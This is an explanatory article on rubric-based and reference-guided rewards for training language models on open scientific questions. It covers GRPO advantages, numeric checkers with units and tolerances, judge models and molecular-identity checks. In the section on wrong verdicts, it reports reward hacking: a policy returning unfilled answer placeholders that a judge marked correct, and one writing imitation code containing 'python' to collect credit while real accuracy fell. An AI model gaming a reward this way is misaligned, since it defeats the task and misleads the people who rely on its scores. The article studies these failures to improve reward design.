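# Rubric-based and reference-guided rewards for open-ended scientific questions

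## From checkable answers to open scientific questions

Rubric-based and reference-guided rewards are methods for scoring a language model's answers during training when no program can check whether the answers are right. They are used in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and changes so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and the score is called the reward. Many of the questions that need these rewards come from chemistry, biology and medicine, because a good answer in those fields is often a paragraph of reasoning, a laboratory plan or clinical advice.

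Rubric-based and reference-guided rewards grew out of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a simpler method in which a program or fixed test decides whether each answer earns the reward. The program extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with an answer key, or runs the policy's code against a set of tests. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, trace the term to Tülu 3, a recipe for training language models. RLVR is cheap and needs no human grader, and many researchers assumed that a policy could hardly cheat it. However, according to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers recognise 86 to 93% of correct mathematical answers on average, but only 35 to 58% of correct answers to general science questions.

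### One step of training

The usual training algorithm is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a cheaper variant of an older method. The older method trains a second model, about as large as the policy, to predict how well an answer ought to score. GRPO does without that model and lets several answers to the same question serve as each other's yardstick. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one step into four parts:

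1. The policy writes a group of answers to one question. The first GRPO experiments used 64.
2. A checker or a judge model (a language model that grades answers) gives each answer a reward r.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage, A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. An update to the policy makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

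Suppose the policy writes eight answers, and the two right ones get a reward of 1 while the other six get 0. The rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and the eight advantages add up to zero.

If all eight answers are right, every reward equals the mean, every numerator is zero, and the reward gives the update no direction. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The same happens when all eight are wrong, because the algorithm uses only the differences in reward within a group. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups with equal rewards made up as much as 90% of a training batch. Partial credit is attractive on hard questions partly because it can separate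 answers that would often all score zero under an all-or-nothing reward.

The formula has side effects that matter a good deal when the scores come from a judge model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on questions where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. If one answer in sixteen earns the reward, its advantage is about +3.9. If that reward is a grading mistake, training reinforces the mistake more strongly than anything else in the batch. Similarly, four answers with graded scores of 0.42, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.48 receive the same advantages as four with scores of 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, so a judge model's slight preference can count for as much as a large difference in quality.

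In the basic version of GRPO, every token (word or piece of a word) in an answer carries the same advantage, so if a derivation contains a false step but reaches the right number by luck, the update reinforces the false step along with everything else. The policy also has to happen on good answers before the algorithm can reinforce them. Rad and colleagues compare the process to natural selection. Kinds of answer with above-average reward spread and the others die out, but in their model, selection alone cannot introduce a kind of answer that the policy never produces.

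### What can be checked, and by whom

In *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) define a question as verifiable if its reference answer (the stored answer against which a response is compared) can be validated deterministically, as a number, a mathematical expression or a multiple-choice letter can. All other questions are open-ended. Their collection of about a million science questions contains 461,000 verifiable and 545,000 open-ended ones. This proportion partly reflects their filters, which removed open-ended mathematics and every question that a mid-sized model always solved.

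The labels "verifiable" and "open-ended" each cover many kinds of question, so the table sorts questions by the form of the answer. A checker here is a program that grades by rule. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria written for one question or one kind of question. A penalty criterion lowers the reward when the response does something undesirable.

| The answer is | Example | Usual reward | What makes the decision |
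|---|---|---|---|
| A number with a unit | What pressure does one mole of ideal gas exert in 10 litres at 300 K? (249 kPa) | Checker with unit conversion and a tolerance | A program |
| A molecule | Write ethanol in SMILES, a notation that puts a structure into a line of text (CCO) | Checker for molecular identity | A chemistry program |
| A short fact | Which enzyme unwinds DNA before a cell copies it? (helicase) | Grading against a reference answer | A judge model with the stored answer in view |
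| An explanation | Why does boric acid dissolve better in ethanol than in benzene? | Rubric | A judge model with the criteria in view |
| An experimental plan | How would you test whether a new compound slows the growth of a bacterium? | Rubric | A judge model that reads the plan; nobody runs the experiment |
| Medical advice | How much sodium bicarbonate should this patient with severe acidosis get in the first four hours? | Rubric, often with penalty criteria | A judge model, on criteria from physicians or from another model |

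The bicarbonate question, from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), has a numeric answer but doesn't belong in the top row. For a 65 kg patient with a base deficit of 40 mEq/L, the standard formula (deficit × weight × 0.3) gives 780 mEq, but the reference answer recommends about 150 mEq because a rapid full correction is dangerous. A numeric checker set to 150 would pass a response that reached the figure by accident and fail one that gave a good reason for a slightly different cautious dose. The paper instead uses a rubric with seven criteria. The formula and the recommended dose each carry a weight of 5, the reason for a partial correction carries 4, and a response that leaves out the risk of overcorrection loses a point.

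Whether a question is checkable also depends on how it is posed. Chen and colleagues discuss a multiple-choice item about which energy difference would let an observer distinguish two quantum states with lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. Only one of the four options is correct, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, so a program can grade the answer by comparing strings. Without the options, any value well above 10⁻⁷ electronvolts is correct, and the program would have to check the inequality instead.

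Gunjal and colleagues observe that RLVR is formally a rubric with a single criterion, of weight one, which a program marks as met or not met. This is correct as algebra, and in every row of the table the reward is a number that goes into the same advantage formula. The rows differ in how the verdict is reached. Further down the table, it depends more on a language model's reading of a text and less on anything a second person could recompute. Even the upper rows make some use of models. One task in the chemistry work of Narayanan and colleagues is to change a molecule so as to raise or lower its solubility, and part of the verdict comes from a trained predictor, with no measurement of the resulting molecule's solubility.

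### Wrong verdicts, and what optimisation does with them

A false positive is credit given for a wrong answer or an unmet criterion, and a false negative is credit withheld for a right answer or a met criterion. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that receive the reward, and the false-negative rate is the share of right answers that do not.

Chen and colleagues found both kinds of error on science questions when they tried a judge model that compared each final answer with the reference and returned one or zero. It gave zero to an adequate answer about leiomyoma, a benign tumour, because the answer left out secondary details such as the usual sites. It gave one to an answer about the causes of a condition that, by the researchers' own count, matched only one of the reference's four items. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*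 (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how rule-based checkers tend to reject correct answers and judge models tend to accept wrong ones. For example, a brittle rule rejects 12/36 when the reference answer is 1/3, while a confident opening phrase can lead a judge model to accept a wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi find the same tendency across their 58 studies, but with enough exceptions that they attribute the direction of error to what the grader tests and who built it.

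These definitions depend on what the designer means by "right". A correct final number at the end of a flawed derivation is a true positive if the designer only wants the number but, as Gupta and Joshi point out, a false positive if the designer wants sound reasoning. Sound reasoning is surely the relevant standard for a scientific explanation, and it is much harder to apply.

Grading errors in a one-off evaluation distort only the score, which an analyst who knows the error rates can correct. Training uses the verdicts to update the model, so errors in them also affect the model itself.

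The mildest case is random error, which affects right and wrong answers at fixed rates, whatever the answer looks like. A right answer then earns an average reward of 1 − FN, where FN is the false-negative rate, and a wrong answer earns FP, the false-positive rate. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so only the difference between these rewards, J = 1 − FN − FP, remains as a learning signal. With FP at 0.2 and FN at 0.3, the difference shrinks from 1 to 0.5. In the mathematical model of Rad and colleagues, learning slows as J falls, stops when J is zero and reverses when J is negative, but for any positive J the policy eventually reaches the same end point. Real runs have a fixed budget, and Gupta and Joshi report that random errors can also lower their final accuracy.

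However, graders seldom err at random. They err on answers with particular features, and a policy can learn to produce those features. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested this on long sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 by planting faults in an otherwise perfect checker. One fault was a tolerance loose enough to accept near misses. The false-positive rate climbed to nearly 100% by about step 50. From then on, almost every answer in every group earned the reward, and training stalled because, as explained earlier, equal scores produce zero advantages. Another fault gave credit to any response that contained the word "python". The policy learned to write imitation computer code with an arbitrary number as the output instead of calculating, and its real accuracy fell almost to zero. This kind of collapse can happen even when the false-positive rate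 starts very low, so auditing the grader before training may give little warning.

False negatives did less damage in these experiments. When the checker rejected correct answers in one common format, the policy dropped the format and caught up later. False negatives may do more damage on open scientific questions. If some right answers in a group pass and another fails, the failed one receives the same negative advantage as the wrong ones, and the update makes it less likely. In arithmetic, the policy loses only a way of typesetting the answer, but in biology it could lose an unfashionable but valid hypothesis, or a protocol that the reference answer's writer did not think of. This is an inference from the formula, and arithmetic experiments on two fairly small models cannot confirm or refute it.

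Reward hacking occurs when the measured reward rises while the quality it stands for stays the same or falls. It need not look like cunning. Chen and colleagues ended their instructions to the policy with a template for the final answer, and in an early run some responses returned the placeholder unfilled. The judge model marked them correct. On a question about crustacean larvae, it credited the response with a full sentence on dispersal, feeding and growth, although the extracted final answer contained only the placeholder. The policy collapsed into producing placeholders before it had completed one pass through the training data. The researchers then told the judge model to check that an answer was complete and meaningful. The leiomyoma error and its counterpart occurred after that fix.

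A more accurate judge model would have caught the placeholders, but it would not help when the criteria are wrong, a distinction Gupta and Joshi stress. The boric acid question in Gunjal and colleagues' collection also asks about "immulcifiers", presumably a misspelling of emulsifiers. The rubric repeats the word and lists an explanation of how immulcifiers affect solubility as an important criterion, with a weight of 4 (the correct direction of solubility has a weight of 5). A judge model that applied this rubric perfectly would reward a policy for explaining the effects of a substance that does not exist, and would mark down a response that only pointed out the mistake.

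The question for each of these rewards is whether it measures scientific quality or only visible signs of it, such as the expected term, the stated control, the sentence of caution, or the look of a worked derivation. Most good answers show these signs, which is why a judge model can grade at all. But training tends to push the policy toward answers that show the signs without the quality. Detecting this requires a second verdict that the policy was not trained on. Egashira and colleagues chose arithmetic because a perfect checker can supply that verdict. For an explanation, an experimental plan or medical advice, it has to come from an expert, a laboratory, or another judge model that may share the first one's faults.

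## Checking numbers with units, tolerance and rounding

A checker for arithmetic can be perfect because it only compares bare numbers. Most numbers in science have units and are calculated from rounded constants or measured data, and their sign can depend on a convention. A checker for scientific answers therefore needs rules for which differences from the reference answer count as errors.

### From response to verdict

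The checker first has to find the answer. The policy is usually told to put its final answer in a box, a typesetting command that a program can search for. In *Physics-R1*, Yang (2026) trains a model on physics problems with a checker that takes the last box in the response and counts opening and closing braces, so that a fraction inside a square root does not cut the answer short. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) rely mainly on code instead. For each of their 436 atmospheric-science problems, the model writes a short program, and the grader runs it and takes the number and the unit from the output. They use this grader only to evaluate models, but the same grading rule could serve as a reward.

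Next, the checker converts the text to a number, because a string comparison would treat 24800, 2.48 × 10⁴ and 124000/5 as different answers even though they are equal. Commas are ambiguous because English uses them to separate thousands and German uses them as decimal points, so "24,800" could mean 24.8. Yang's checker rewrites typeset fractions and multiplication signs as plain arithmetic and evaluates the result. If that fails, it takes the number at the start of the text. When the reference is a formula, a computer-algebra program subtracts one expression from the other and tests whether the difference simplifies to zero.

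Ran and colleagues convert units with a fixed table of conversion factors, which covers compound units and temperature scales with different zero points. They convert only when the reference and the answer both state a unit. In *QCBench*, a set of 350 chemistry calculations, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to make conversion unnecessary by telling the model which unit to use, and they ask for the unit outside the boxed answer. Yang describes no conversion step. A rule that reads only the leading number would accept 24.8 J/mol when the reference is 24.8 kJ/mol and reject the correct 24,800 J/mol.

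For the comparison itself, Ran and colleagues pass an answer a if

min |a − e| / |e| ≤ 0.05,

where the minimum runs over all accepted values e. A quantity has more than one accepted value when the sign or another convention is open. For example, some chemists would write the heat that a reaction gives off as 24.8 kJ/mol and others as −24.8 kJ/mol. Because the rule takes the smallest error, the answer only has to be close to one of the accepted values.

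The formula divides by the reference, so it is undefined when the reference is zero. In that case, Ran and colleagues use an absolute tolerance and accept any answer between −0.05 and 0.05. The result then depends on the unit. An answer of 40 metres would be rejected if checked in metres but accepted if checked in kilometres, where it is 0.04.

Accepting both signs is safe only if the sign convention is open. Xie and colleagues describe a question about the free energy corresponding to the dissociation constant of a protein dimer (two protein molecules bound together). The reference answer was 34.2, and the model Grok-4 answered −34.2. A numeric comparison rejects this answer, but xVerify, a small judge model that the researchers used as a second grader, accepted it, and they count this in its favour. If the unit is kJ/mol and the temperature is 25 °C, a dissociation energy of +34.2 gives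 a dissociation constant of about one in a million, so the two molecules hold together well, whereas −34.2 gives a constant of about a million, so they separate. The negative value is correct for binding, the reverse process, so accepting it is defensible only if the question left the direction open.

Many questions require several numbers. In the atmospheric-science set, 138 of the 436 problems require at least two quantities and one requires fourteen, and a problem passes only if every quantity does. If a model got each part right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass a fourteen-part problem only about 49% of the time. If this rule were used as a reward, it would often give every answer in a group zero. Xie and colleagues split such problems into separate questions or, in two cases, ask for the sum of the answers. A sum is easy to grade, but errors in opposite directions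 can cancel.

### One reference and five answers

Suppose the reference answer is 24.8 kJ/mol for a reaction's standard free energy change. The table applies the unit rule of Ran and colleagues at three tolerances: 5%, which they use; 1%, which Yang uses; and one in a million, the default in the simpler of QCBench's two tolerance modes.

| Answer | Value compared (kJ/mol) | Relative error | 5% | 1% | One in a million |
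|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,800 J/mol | 24.8 | 0 | pass | pass | pass |
| 5.93 kcal/mol | 24.811 | 0.045% | pass | pass | fail |
| 25 kJ/mol | 25 | 0.81% | pass | pass | fail |
| 24.8, no unit | 24.8 (assumed) | 0 | pass | pass | pass |
| 24.8 J/mol | 0.0248 | 99.9% | fail | fail | fail |

The answer in kilocalories is a false negative at the tightest tolerance, because it is the correct conversion rounded to three significant figures, like the reference. The answer of 25 kJ/mol is correct to two significant figures, and whether that is enough depends on the question.

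No tolerance can determine whether 24.8 without a unit is correct. The checker treats it as kilojoules, although the policy's answer may have been in joules. By the same rule, 24,800 without a unit fails even if the policy worked correctly in joules. A checker that required units would fail both answers, even when the question had already named the unit. But under the lenient rule, a policy that often gets the digits right and the unit wrong would get more reward in training by leaving the unit out.

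### Where a relative tolerance misleads

A 5% tolerance is stricter for some quantities than for others. Healthy arterial blood has a pH of about 7.40, and 5% of that is 0.37, so the checker accepts anything from 7.03 to 7.77. Because the pH scale is logarithmic, a difference of 0.37 changes the hydrogen ion concentration by a factor of 10^0.37, or about 2.3. The accepted range therefore runs from 93 down to 17 nanomoles per litre, around a correct value of 40, and a patient at either end would be in serious danger. A 5% tolerance on the concentration itself would allow an error of only about 0.02 pH units. An absolute tolerance suits pH much better.

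The size of a percentage tolerance on a temperature depends on the scale, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. If the reference answer is 25 °C, a 5% tolerance is 1.25 degrees in Celsius but almost 15 degrees in kelvin, where the reference is 298.15 K. An answer of 35 °C therefore fails if the checker compares in Celsius and passes if it converts to kelvin first. Temperature differences need a separate conversion rule. A rise of 10 °C is a rise of 10 K, but a converter that uses only the unit may turn it into 283 K.

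Even for the free energy in the table, a small error can matter. An error of 5% in 24.8 kJ/mol is 1.24 kJ/mol, which at 25 °C changes the equilibrium constant by a factor of about 1.65. An answer with this error could therefore pass if the question asks for the energy but fail by a wide margin if it asks for the constant.

### How much the rules change the score

Ran and colleagues relaxed the tolerance from 5% to 20% on 670 questions from another group's benchmark. The accuracy of six models rose by only 1.9 to 3.4 percentage points, evidently because most wrong answers were far from the correct value.

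Faulty reference answers mattered more. Of the 67 templates behind these questions, 19 had faulty reference answers, and excluding those templates raised accuracy by 6 to 18 points. The audit had first flagged 21, but two of the answers were correct and used a different unit. Models also scored 12 to 27 points higher when they chose from four options than when they had to compute the answer, even after the researchers corrected for guessing and excluded the faulty templates. One reason, seen in the responses, is that a model often computed the same wrong number in both formats and, when given options, picked the nearest one. A list of options can therefore let wrong numbers pass, as a very wide tolerance would.

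Tolerance had a much larger effect in QCBench, where Xie and colleagues started from near-exact agreement. As they loosened the requirement, Grok-3's score rose from about 38% to 68%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from about 17% to 43%. Rounding surely explains part of this increase, but a tolerance of 5% would already allow for it. The loosest settings may also have credited wrong answers.

The main results of QCBench compare xVerify, which the researchers call strict, with a tolerance mode that accounts for the number of decimal places in the reference. Oddly, several strong models score higher under xVerify, with Grok-4 rising from 43.3% to 46.1% and DeepSeek-R1 from 38.4% to 42.7%. Xie and colleagues attribute this to self-correction, suggesting that a strong model retraces its steps when it has to verify its work. But xVerify only grades finished responses, so no model gets a chance to correct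 anything. A simpler explanation is that xVerify is in some ways more lenient than the tolerance mode, as its verdict on the protein dimer suggests.

Some weaker models lose points under xVerify, and one example shows a fault in the numeric comparison. The reference was 3.548 × 10⁻²⁷, and a model answered 3.54 × 10⁻²⁴, which is about a thousand times too large. The researchers explain that the difference looks small because both numbers are tiny. Absolute comparison carries this risk, whereas any reasonable relative tolerance would have rejected the answer.

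A hybrid design uses a program for the calculation and a judge model for the verdict. *CoSineVerifier* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) gives a judge model with four billion parameters a Python interpreter and a unit converter. If the reference and the response express a value through different formulas, the judge model can evaluate both and compare the results. Its verdicts were 89.7% accurate on SCI-Bench, one of three test sets, compared with 82.4% for its base model, 87.5% for OpenAI's o3, 85.3% for the much larger CompassVerifier-32B and 78.1% for a version of xVerify with eight billion parameters. On VerifyBench, where most graders do well, it scored 96.6% and o3 scored 96.1%. On the harder part of VerifyBench, it scored 91.9% and o3 scored 88.7%.

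These are good results for a small model, but about one verdict in ten on SCI-Bench is still wrong. They also don't isolate the effect of the tools, because the judge model had extra training too. In that training, a correct verdict scored 1.5 points if the judge model had used a tool and 1 if it hadn't, while a wrong verdict scored 0 with a tool and −0.5 without. Feng and colleagues intended this to encourage effective tool use, but a tool call adds half a point whether the verdict is right or wrong, so the scheme also rewards unnecessary calls. Even so, the share of correct verdicts among those that used a tool rose from 76% to 90%. As a reward for training other models, CoSineVerifier did better than rival graders on AIME, a mathematics competition. AIME answers are whole numbers, so this result is little evidence of how well it handles units.

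### Partial credit for units and form

A physics response with a wrong number may still have sensible units, a well-formed derivation and a correct energy balance. It seems natural to give some credit for these. Yang tried this as an alternative to a reward of 1 or 0. The alternative adds up five terms:

| Term | Value | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0 or 1 | The boxed answer matches the reference, within 1% if it is a number |
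| Format | 0 or 0.10 | The box is not empty |
| Units | 0 or 0.15 | The response contains at least one unit, and a software library recognises every unit found |
| Symbolic form | 0 or 0.20 | At least one typeset fraction has a numerator and a denominator that a program can read as algebra |
| Conservation | 0 or −0.25 | The answer violates an energy or momentum balance stored with the problem by more than 5% |

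The program then clips the total to the range from −1 to 1. These terms test little physics. The units term would reward a force given in joules, because it checks only whether the joule is a real unit, and an irrelevant fraction can earn the symbolic bonus. Besides the answer term, only the conservation term tests a physical claim, and only some problems have a stored balance.

A wrong answer that collects all the bonuses earns 0.45. A right answer has to be in a non-empty box, so it already has 1.10 points, which clipping reduces to 1. The other bonuses add nothing unless they offset a conservation penalty, which a right answer would incur only if the stored balance contradicted the reference. The bonuses therefore mostly rank wrong answers and hardly ever separate good derivations from poor ones among right answers.

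Yang gives an example with eight answers to a problem whose reference is 19.6 newtons. Four are right and earn 1 each. The wrong answer 42.0 earns 0.45 because the response contains units and a fraction, while 19.8, just outside the 1% tolerance, earns only 0.25 because its derivation contains no fraction. The other two earn 0.30 and 0. With these rewards, GRPO gives 42.0 an advantage of about −0.45 and 19.8 one of about −0.96 (Yang prints slightly different figures), so training discourages the worse answer less than half as strongly as the closer one. The all-or-nothing reward gives both an advantage of −1.

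The problem is worse when the policy produces only the four wrong answers. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the group has no effect. Under the five-term reward, the wrong answer 42.0 has the highest score, gets an advantage of about +1.23, and becomes more likely. Yang filters out problems that the policy never solves, but a problem it solves occasionally can still produce a group with only wrong answers.

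In a direct comparison after 60 training steps, the all-or-nothing reward did better on three of four sets of open-ended physics problems. It scored 32.2% against 23.3% on PhysReason, 45.4% against 40.5% on OlympiadBench-Physics, and 25.6% against 19.2% on Yang's own olympiad set. On the fourth set, the five-term reward was ahead by 0.7 points, about a tie. The comparison used one training run for each reward. Three runs with the all-or-nothing reward varied widely on PhysReason (a standard deviation of 6.4 points) but much less on the two olympiad sets, so the advantage is more convincing there. Yang did not remove the terms one at a time, so the experiment is evidence against the five-term reward as a whole but doesn't identify which bonus lowered the scores.

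### A tolerance drawn at random

A fixed tolerance of 5% treats an error of 4.9% as a full success and one of 5.1% as a complete failure. Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, derive a smoother reward by supposing that nobody knows the right tolerance. The checker could draw a tolerance at random for each answer and pass the answer if its error is no larger. Over many draws, an answer with a small error would pass nearly always and one with a large error almost never. The researchers skip the draws and use the probability of passing as the reward. If the tolerance follows an exponential distribution with mean T, this probability is

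R = exp(−error / T).

With T set to 5%, the answer of 25 kJ/mol from the table would earn 0.85. An error of 5% would earn 0.37 and one of 10% would earn 0.14, while 24.8 J/mol would earn practically nothing. The reward now falls smoothly as the error grows, but someone still has to choose T.

The method suits the task Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues designed it for, which is training models to write programs that solve partial differential equations, such as those for heat flow and fluids. Each program outputs a whole field of values, and two programs that both run can differ in accuracy by orders of magnitude. The full reward multiplies three factors: whether the program runs and returns finite values in the right shape, how close the field is to a hidden reference solution, and how well it satisfies the equation. Because the factors are multiplied, good form cannot make up for a wrong solution,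 as it can in Yang's sum.

Adding the accuracy factor to a reward based only on whether the program ran raised a seven-billion-parameter model's first-attempt pass rate from 58% to 71%. On equation types absent from training, the rate rose from 3% to 10%. These results support rewarding accuracy, but they don't show that a graded reward beats a fixed tolerance, because the comparison didn't include a fixed tolerance.

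A graded reward is harder to justify for single-number questions than for numerical solutions, where half the error usually means a better solution. A wrong formula can land within 10% of the reference by luck, while a sound derivation with one wrong unit prefix can be off by a factor of a thousand. GRPO also enlarges small reward differences, as the previous section explained. If every answer in a group is right and they differ only in rounding, the rewards might be 1.00, 0.99 and 0.85, and the update would train the policy on those rounding differences.

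### What a matching number says about the method

A number within the tolerance is evidence for the method behind it only if other plausible methods would have given a number outside the tolerance. Ran and colleagues describe a problem about the spread of a pollutant on an overcast night that specifies one set of dispersion coefficients. Some strong models named that set in their answers but calculated with another. Only 2 of 48 attempts passed, so the checker caught the substitution in this case. If the two sets had given results within 5% of each other, the checker would have passed both the number and the false statement about which coefficients produced it.

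Running the policy's code ensures that a program produced the number. (The researchers confirmed that ten responses, all from smaller models, falsely claimed to have run a calculation.) It doesn't ensure that the program uses the right physics. One test is to change the numbers in the question and check whether the model still answers correctly. Ran and colleagues did this for 346 problems, and accuracy barely changed. This test would catch a memorised answer, but not a memorised formula that still applies to the new numbers.

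They then wrote 67 trap questions, each made by changing one condition of an ordinary problem so that the standard method no longer worked. For example, a trap might push an approximation beyond its valid range. The standard method's answer had to be off by at least 13%, so that a checker with a 5% tolerance would reject it. Counting only traps whose original problem the model had solved, the weakest configuration failed 36% and the strongest 3%. The low figure probably understates how often the strongest models fail, because the researchers kept a trap only if a frontier model could solve it. In the clearest case of an approximation outside its range, seven of the nine configurations returned exactly the wrong value the researchers had predicted.

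## Checking whether two molecular structures are the same

A checker can compare numerical answers by testing whether their difference is small. When the answer is a molecular structure, the checker must instead determine whether two pieces of text describe the same molecule, and what chemists mean by "the same" depends on the question.

### From a string to a structure

A SMILES string describes a molecule as a walk from atom to atom. Ethanol has two carbons and an oxygen in a row, so it can be written as `CCO` starting from the carbon end, `OCC` starting from the oxygen end, or `C(O)C` starting from the middle, where the parentheses mark a branch. The notation leaves out most hydrogens because a program can work them out from the number of bonds each atom normally forms. Digits mark where a ring closes, lower-case letters mark aromatic atoms, and the signs @ and @@ record how the groups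 around an atom are arranged in space.

A large molecule has many valid SMILES strings, so a checker that compared raw text would reject most correct answers. This also causes problems when models are trained by imitation. In *MolSight*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a small model to convert drawings of molecules into SMILES strings. They point out that imitation gives conflicting signals when one drawing has several correct strings. Reinforcement learning avoids this if the reward depends on the molecule's structure rather than the string's spelling.

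The standard solution is canonicalisation. A program such as RDKit, an open-source chemistry library, converts the string into a graph of atoms and bonds, ranks the atoms by a rule that depends only on the graph, and writes a new string in that order. All strings for the same graph then become identical, so the checker can compare them as text. Chemistry programs use different ranking rules, so the reference and the answer have to be canonicalised with the same one.

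InChI (International Chemical Identifier) is a second notation, with separate layers for the formula, the connections between atoms, the hydrogens, the charge and the arrangement in space. Its standard form is designed to give the same identifier to some structures that canonical SMILES distinguishes. The table compares the two notations on four pairs of structures.

| Pair | SMILES strings | Canonical SMILES | Standard InChI | What a chemist would want |
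|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethanol, written twice | `CCO` and `OCC` | Same | Same | Same |
| L-alanine and D-alanine, which are mirror images | `C[C@H](N)C(=O)O` and `C[C@@H](N)C(=O)O` | Different | Different | Different |
| 2-hydroxypyridine and 2-pyridone | `Oc1ccccn1` and `O=c1cccc[nH]1` | Different | Same | Usually the same |
| Acetic acid and its sodium salt | `CC(=O)O` and `CC(=O)[O-].[Na+]` | Different | Different | Depends on the question |

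The two forms of alanine have the same atoms and bonds but are mirror images of each other. Living cells build their proteins from the L form, so a checker that removed the marks showing spatial arrangement before comparing structures would accept a biologically wrong answer. Keeping the marks can make the checker reject a correct answer. If a question asks only for "alanine" and the reference is the L form, the string `CC(N)C(=O)O` fails because it doesn't specify the arrangement, even though it answers the question.

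2-Hydroxypyridine and 2-pyridone are tautomers that differ in the position of one hydrogen, which moves readily between oxygen and nitrogen in solution. Standard InChI treats this hydrogen as mobile and gives both forms the same identifier, so a check that compares identifiers would accept either one. This is the better result if the question asks for a compound. If it asks which form predominates in water, the correct answer is 2-pyridone, but the check would also accept 2-hydroxypyridine. Standard InChI does not merge all tautomers. For example, it gives acetone and its enol form different identifiers.

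No single rule for tautomers and salts suits every question a molecular checker grades. A pharmacologist who wants the active part of a drug would usually accept either acetic acid or sodium acetate, but a chemist weighing out one mole needs 60 grams of the acid or 82 grams of the salt. Such a rule plays the same role as a numeric checker's rule for missing units.

### Credit for a near miss

An exact comparison gives zero both to an answer with one misplaced atom and to a string that doesn't describe a molecule. Some designers distinguish between such answers by giving partial credit for similarity to the correct structure.

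The usual measure starts from a fingerprint, a record of the small fragments that a molecule contains. A common kind, ECFP4, records each atom together with its surroundings up to two bonds away. The Tanimoto similarity of two fingerprints is the number of fragments they share divided by the number that occur in at least one of them:

T = c / (a + b − c),

where a and b are the numbers of fragments in the two molecules and c is the number they share. If the reference has 40 fragments, the answer has 38 and they share 33, then T = 33 / 45, or about 0.73.

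In its usual form, ECFP4 doesn't encode the arrangement of groups in space, so L-alanine and D-alanine have a similarity of 1. Oleic acid and elaidic acid, a trans fat with the same atoms and bonds, also have a similarity of 1, although oleic acid is a liquid at room temperature and elaidic acid is a solid. Moving oleic acid's double bond two carbons along the chain also leaves the similarity at 1, because the fingerprint records only which fragments are present, and the move doesn't change them.

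Similarity is a good measure when the task is to produce a similar molecule. Ouyang, Lan and Lin (2026), in *Adopting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Molecular Generation*, train a model to improve a property of a starting molecule while staying structurally close to it, as drug chemists do when they want to preserve the activity of a known compound. But when there is one right molecule, similarity only measures how many fragments the answer got right, and the missing fragments may be the important ones.

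*Logos* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines strict and partial credit to train models with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters that turn a written description into a molecule. An exact InChI match has a weight of 0.2 in the reward, as does the similarity of the two InChI strings, measured by how many characters must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. The remaining terms have a weight of 0.1 and include similarity on three kinds of fingerprint, correct format and length.

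String similarity is only loosely related to chemical similarity. The InChI strings of L-alanine and D-alanine are each 59 characters long and differ in one character, so their similarity is about 0.98. Conversely, a small change to a molecule can alter the numbering of its atoms and therefore much of the string. If each fingerprint has its own weight of 0.1, the terms that concern the molecule total 0.70 points, and an answer of D-alanine would receive about 0.50 of those points when the reference is L-alanine.

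After training, the smaller Logos model wrote valid molecules for 99.96% of the descriptions in ChEBI-20, a standard test set, compared with 78% for GPT-5. The smaller model found the right molecule in 34% of cases, compared with 56% for the larger Logos model and 25% for GPT-5. Its average similarity on MACCS, a fingerprint that records the presence of certain structural features, was 0.94, even though about two-thirds of its answers were wrong. Wen and colleagues did not test the reward terms separately, so their results don't show whether the partial terms caused the gains.

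Zhang and colleagues did make such a comparison. Their reward is

R = 0.4 × T + 0.6 × S,

where T is Tanimoto similarity and S is what they call the stereochemistry term. S is 1 if the InChIKeys (short codes computed from the InChI) are identical, 0.3 if the two molecules only have the same number of atoms, and 0.1 otherwise. An invalid string earns nothing. Despite its name, S mostly tests whether the whole molecule is right. An unrelated molecule with the right number of atoms gets the same 0.3 as a mirror image.

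Suppose the drawing shows L-alanine, and the model writes it correctly once, writes its mirror image, D-alanine, twice, and produces one invalid string. The rewards are 1, 0.58, 0.58 and 0, which GRPO turns into advantages of about +1.29, +0.11, +0.11 and −1.52. With an all-or-nothing reward, D-alanine would have an advantage of −0.58. Partial credit therefore makes the update slightly encourage D-alanine instead of discouraging it. This may help a model that is still learning to write valid strings. Once the group contains only the two forms of alanine, dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of partial credit, and D-alanine gets the same negative advantage as under the all-or-nothing reward.

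The table gives results on drawings of molecules whose spatial arrangement matters. The first two columns of numbers are for the researchers' own test set, and the last two are for CLEF, a set of patent drawings.

| Training | Own set: fully correct | Own set: average similarity | CLEF: fully correct | CLEF: average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 80.1% | 98.5 | 71.0% | 90.0 |
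| Then T alone as reward | 81.8% | 99.2 | 74.3% | 90.1 |
| Then S alone as reward | 86.5% | 98.9 | 78.4% | 90.0 |
| Then the weighted sum | 87.1% | 99.3 | 80.6% | 90.0 |

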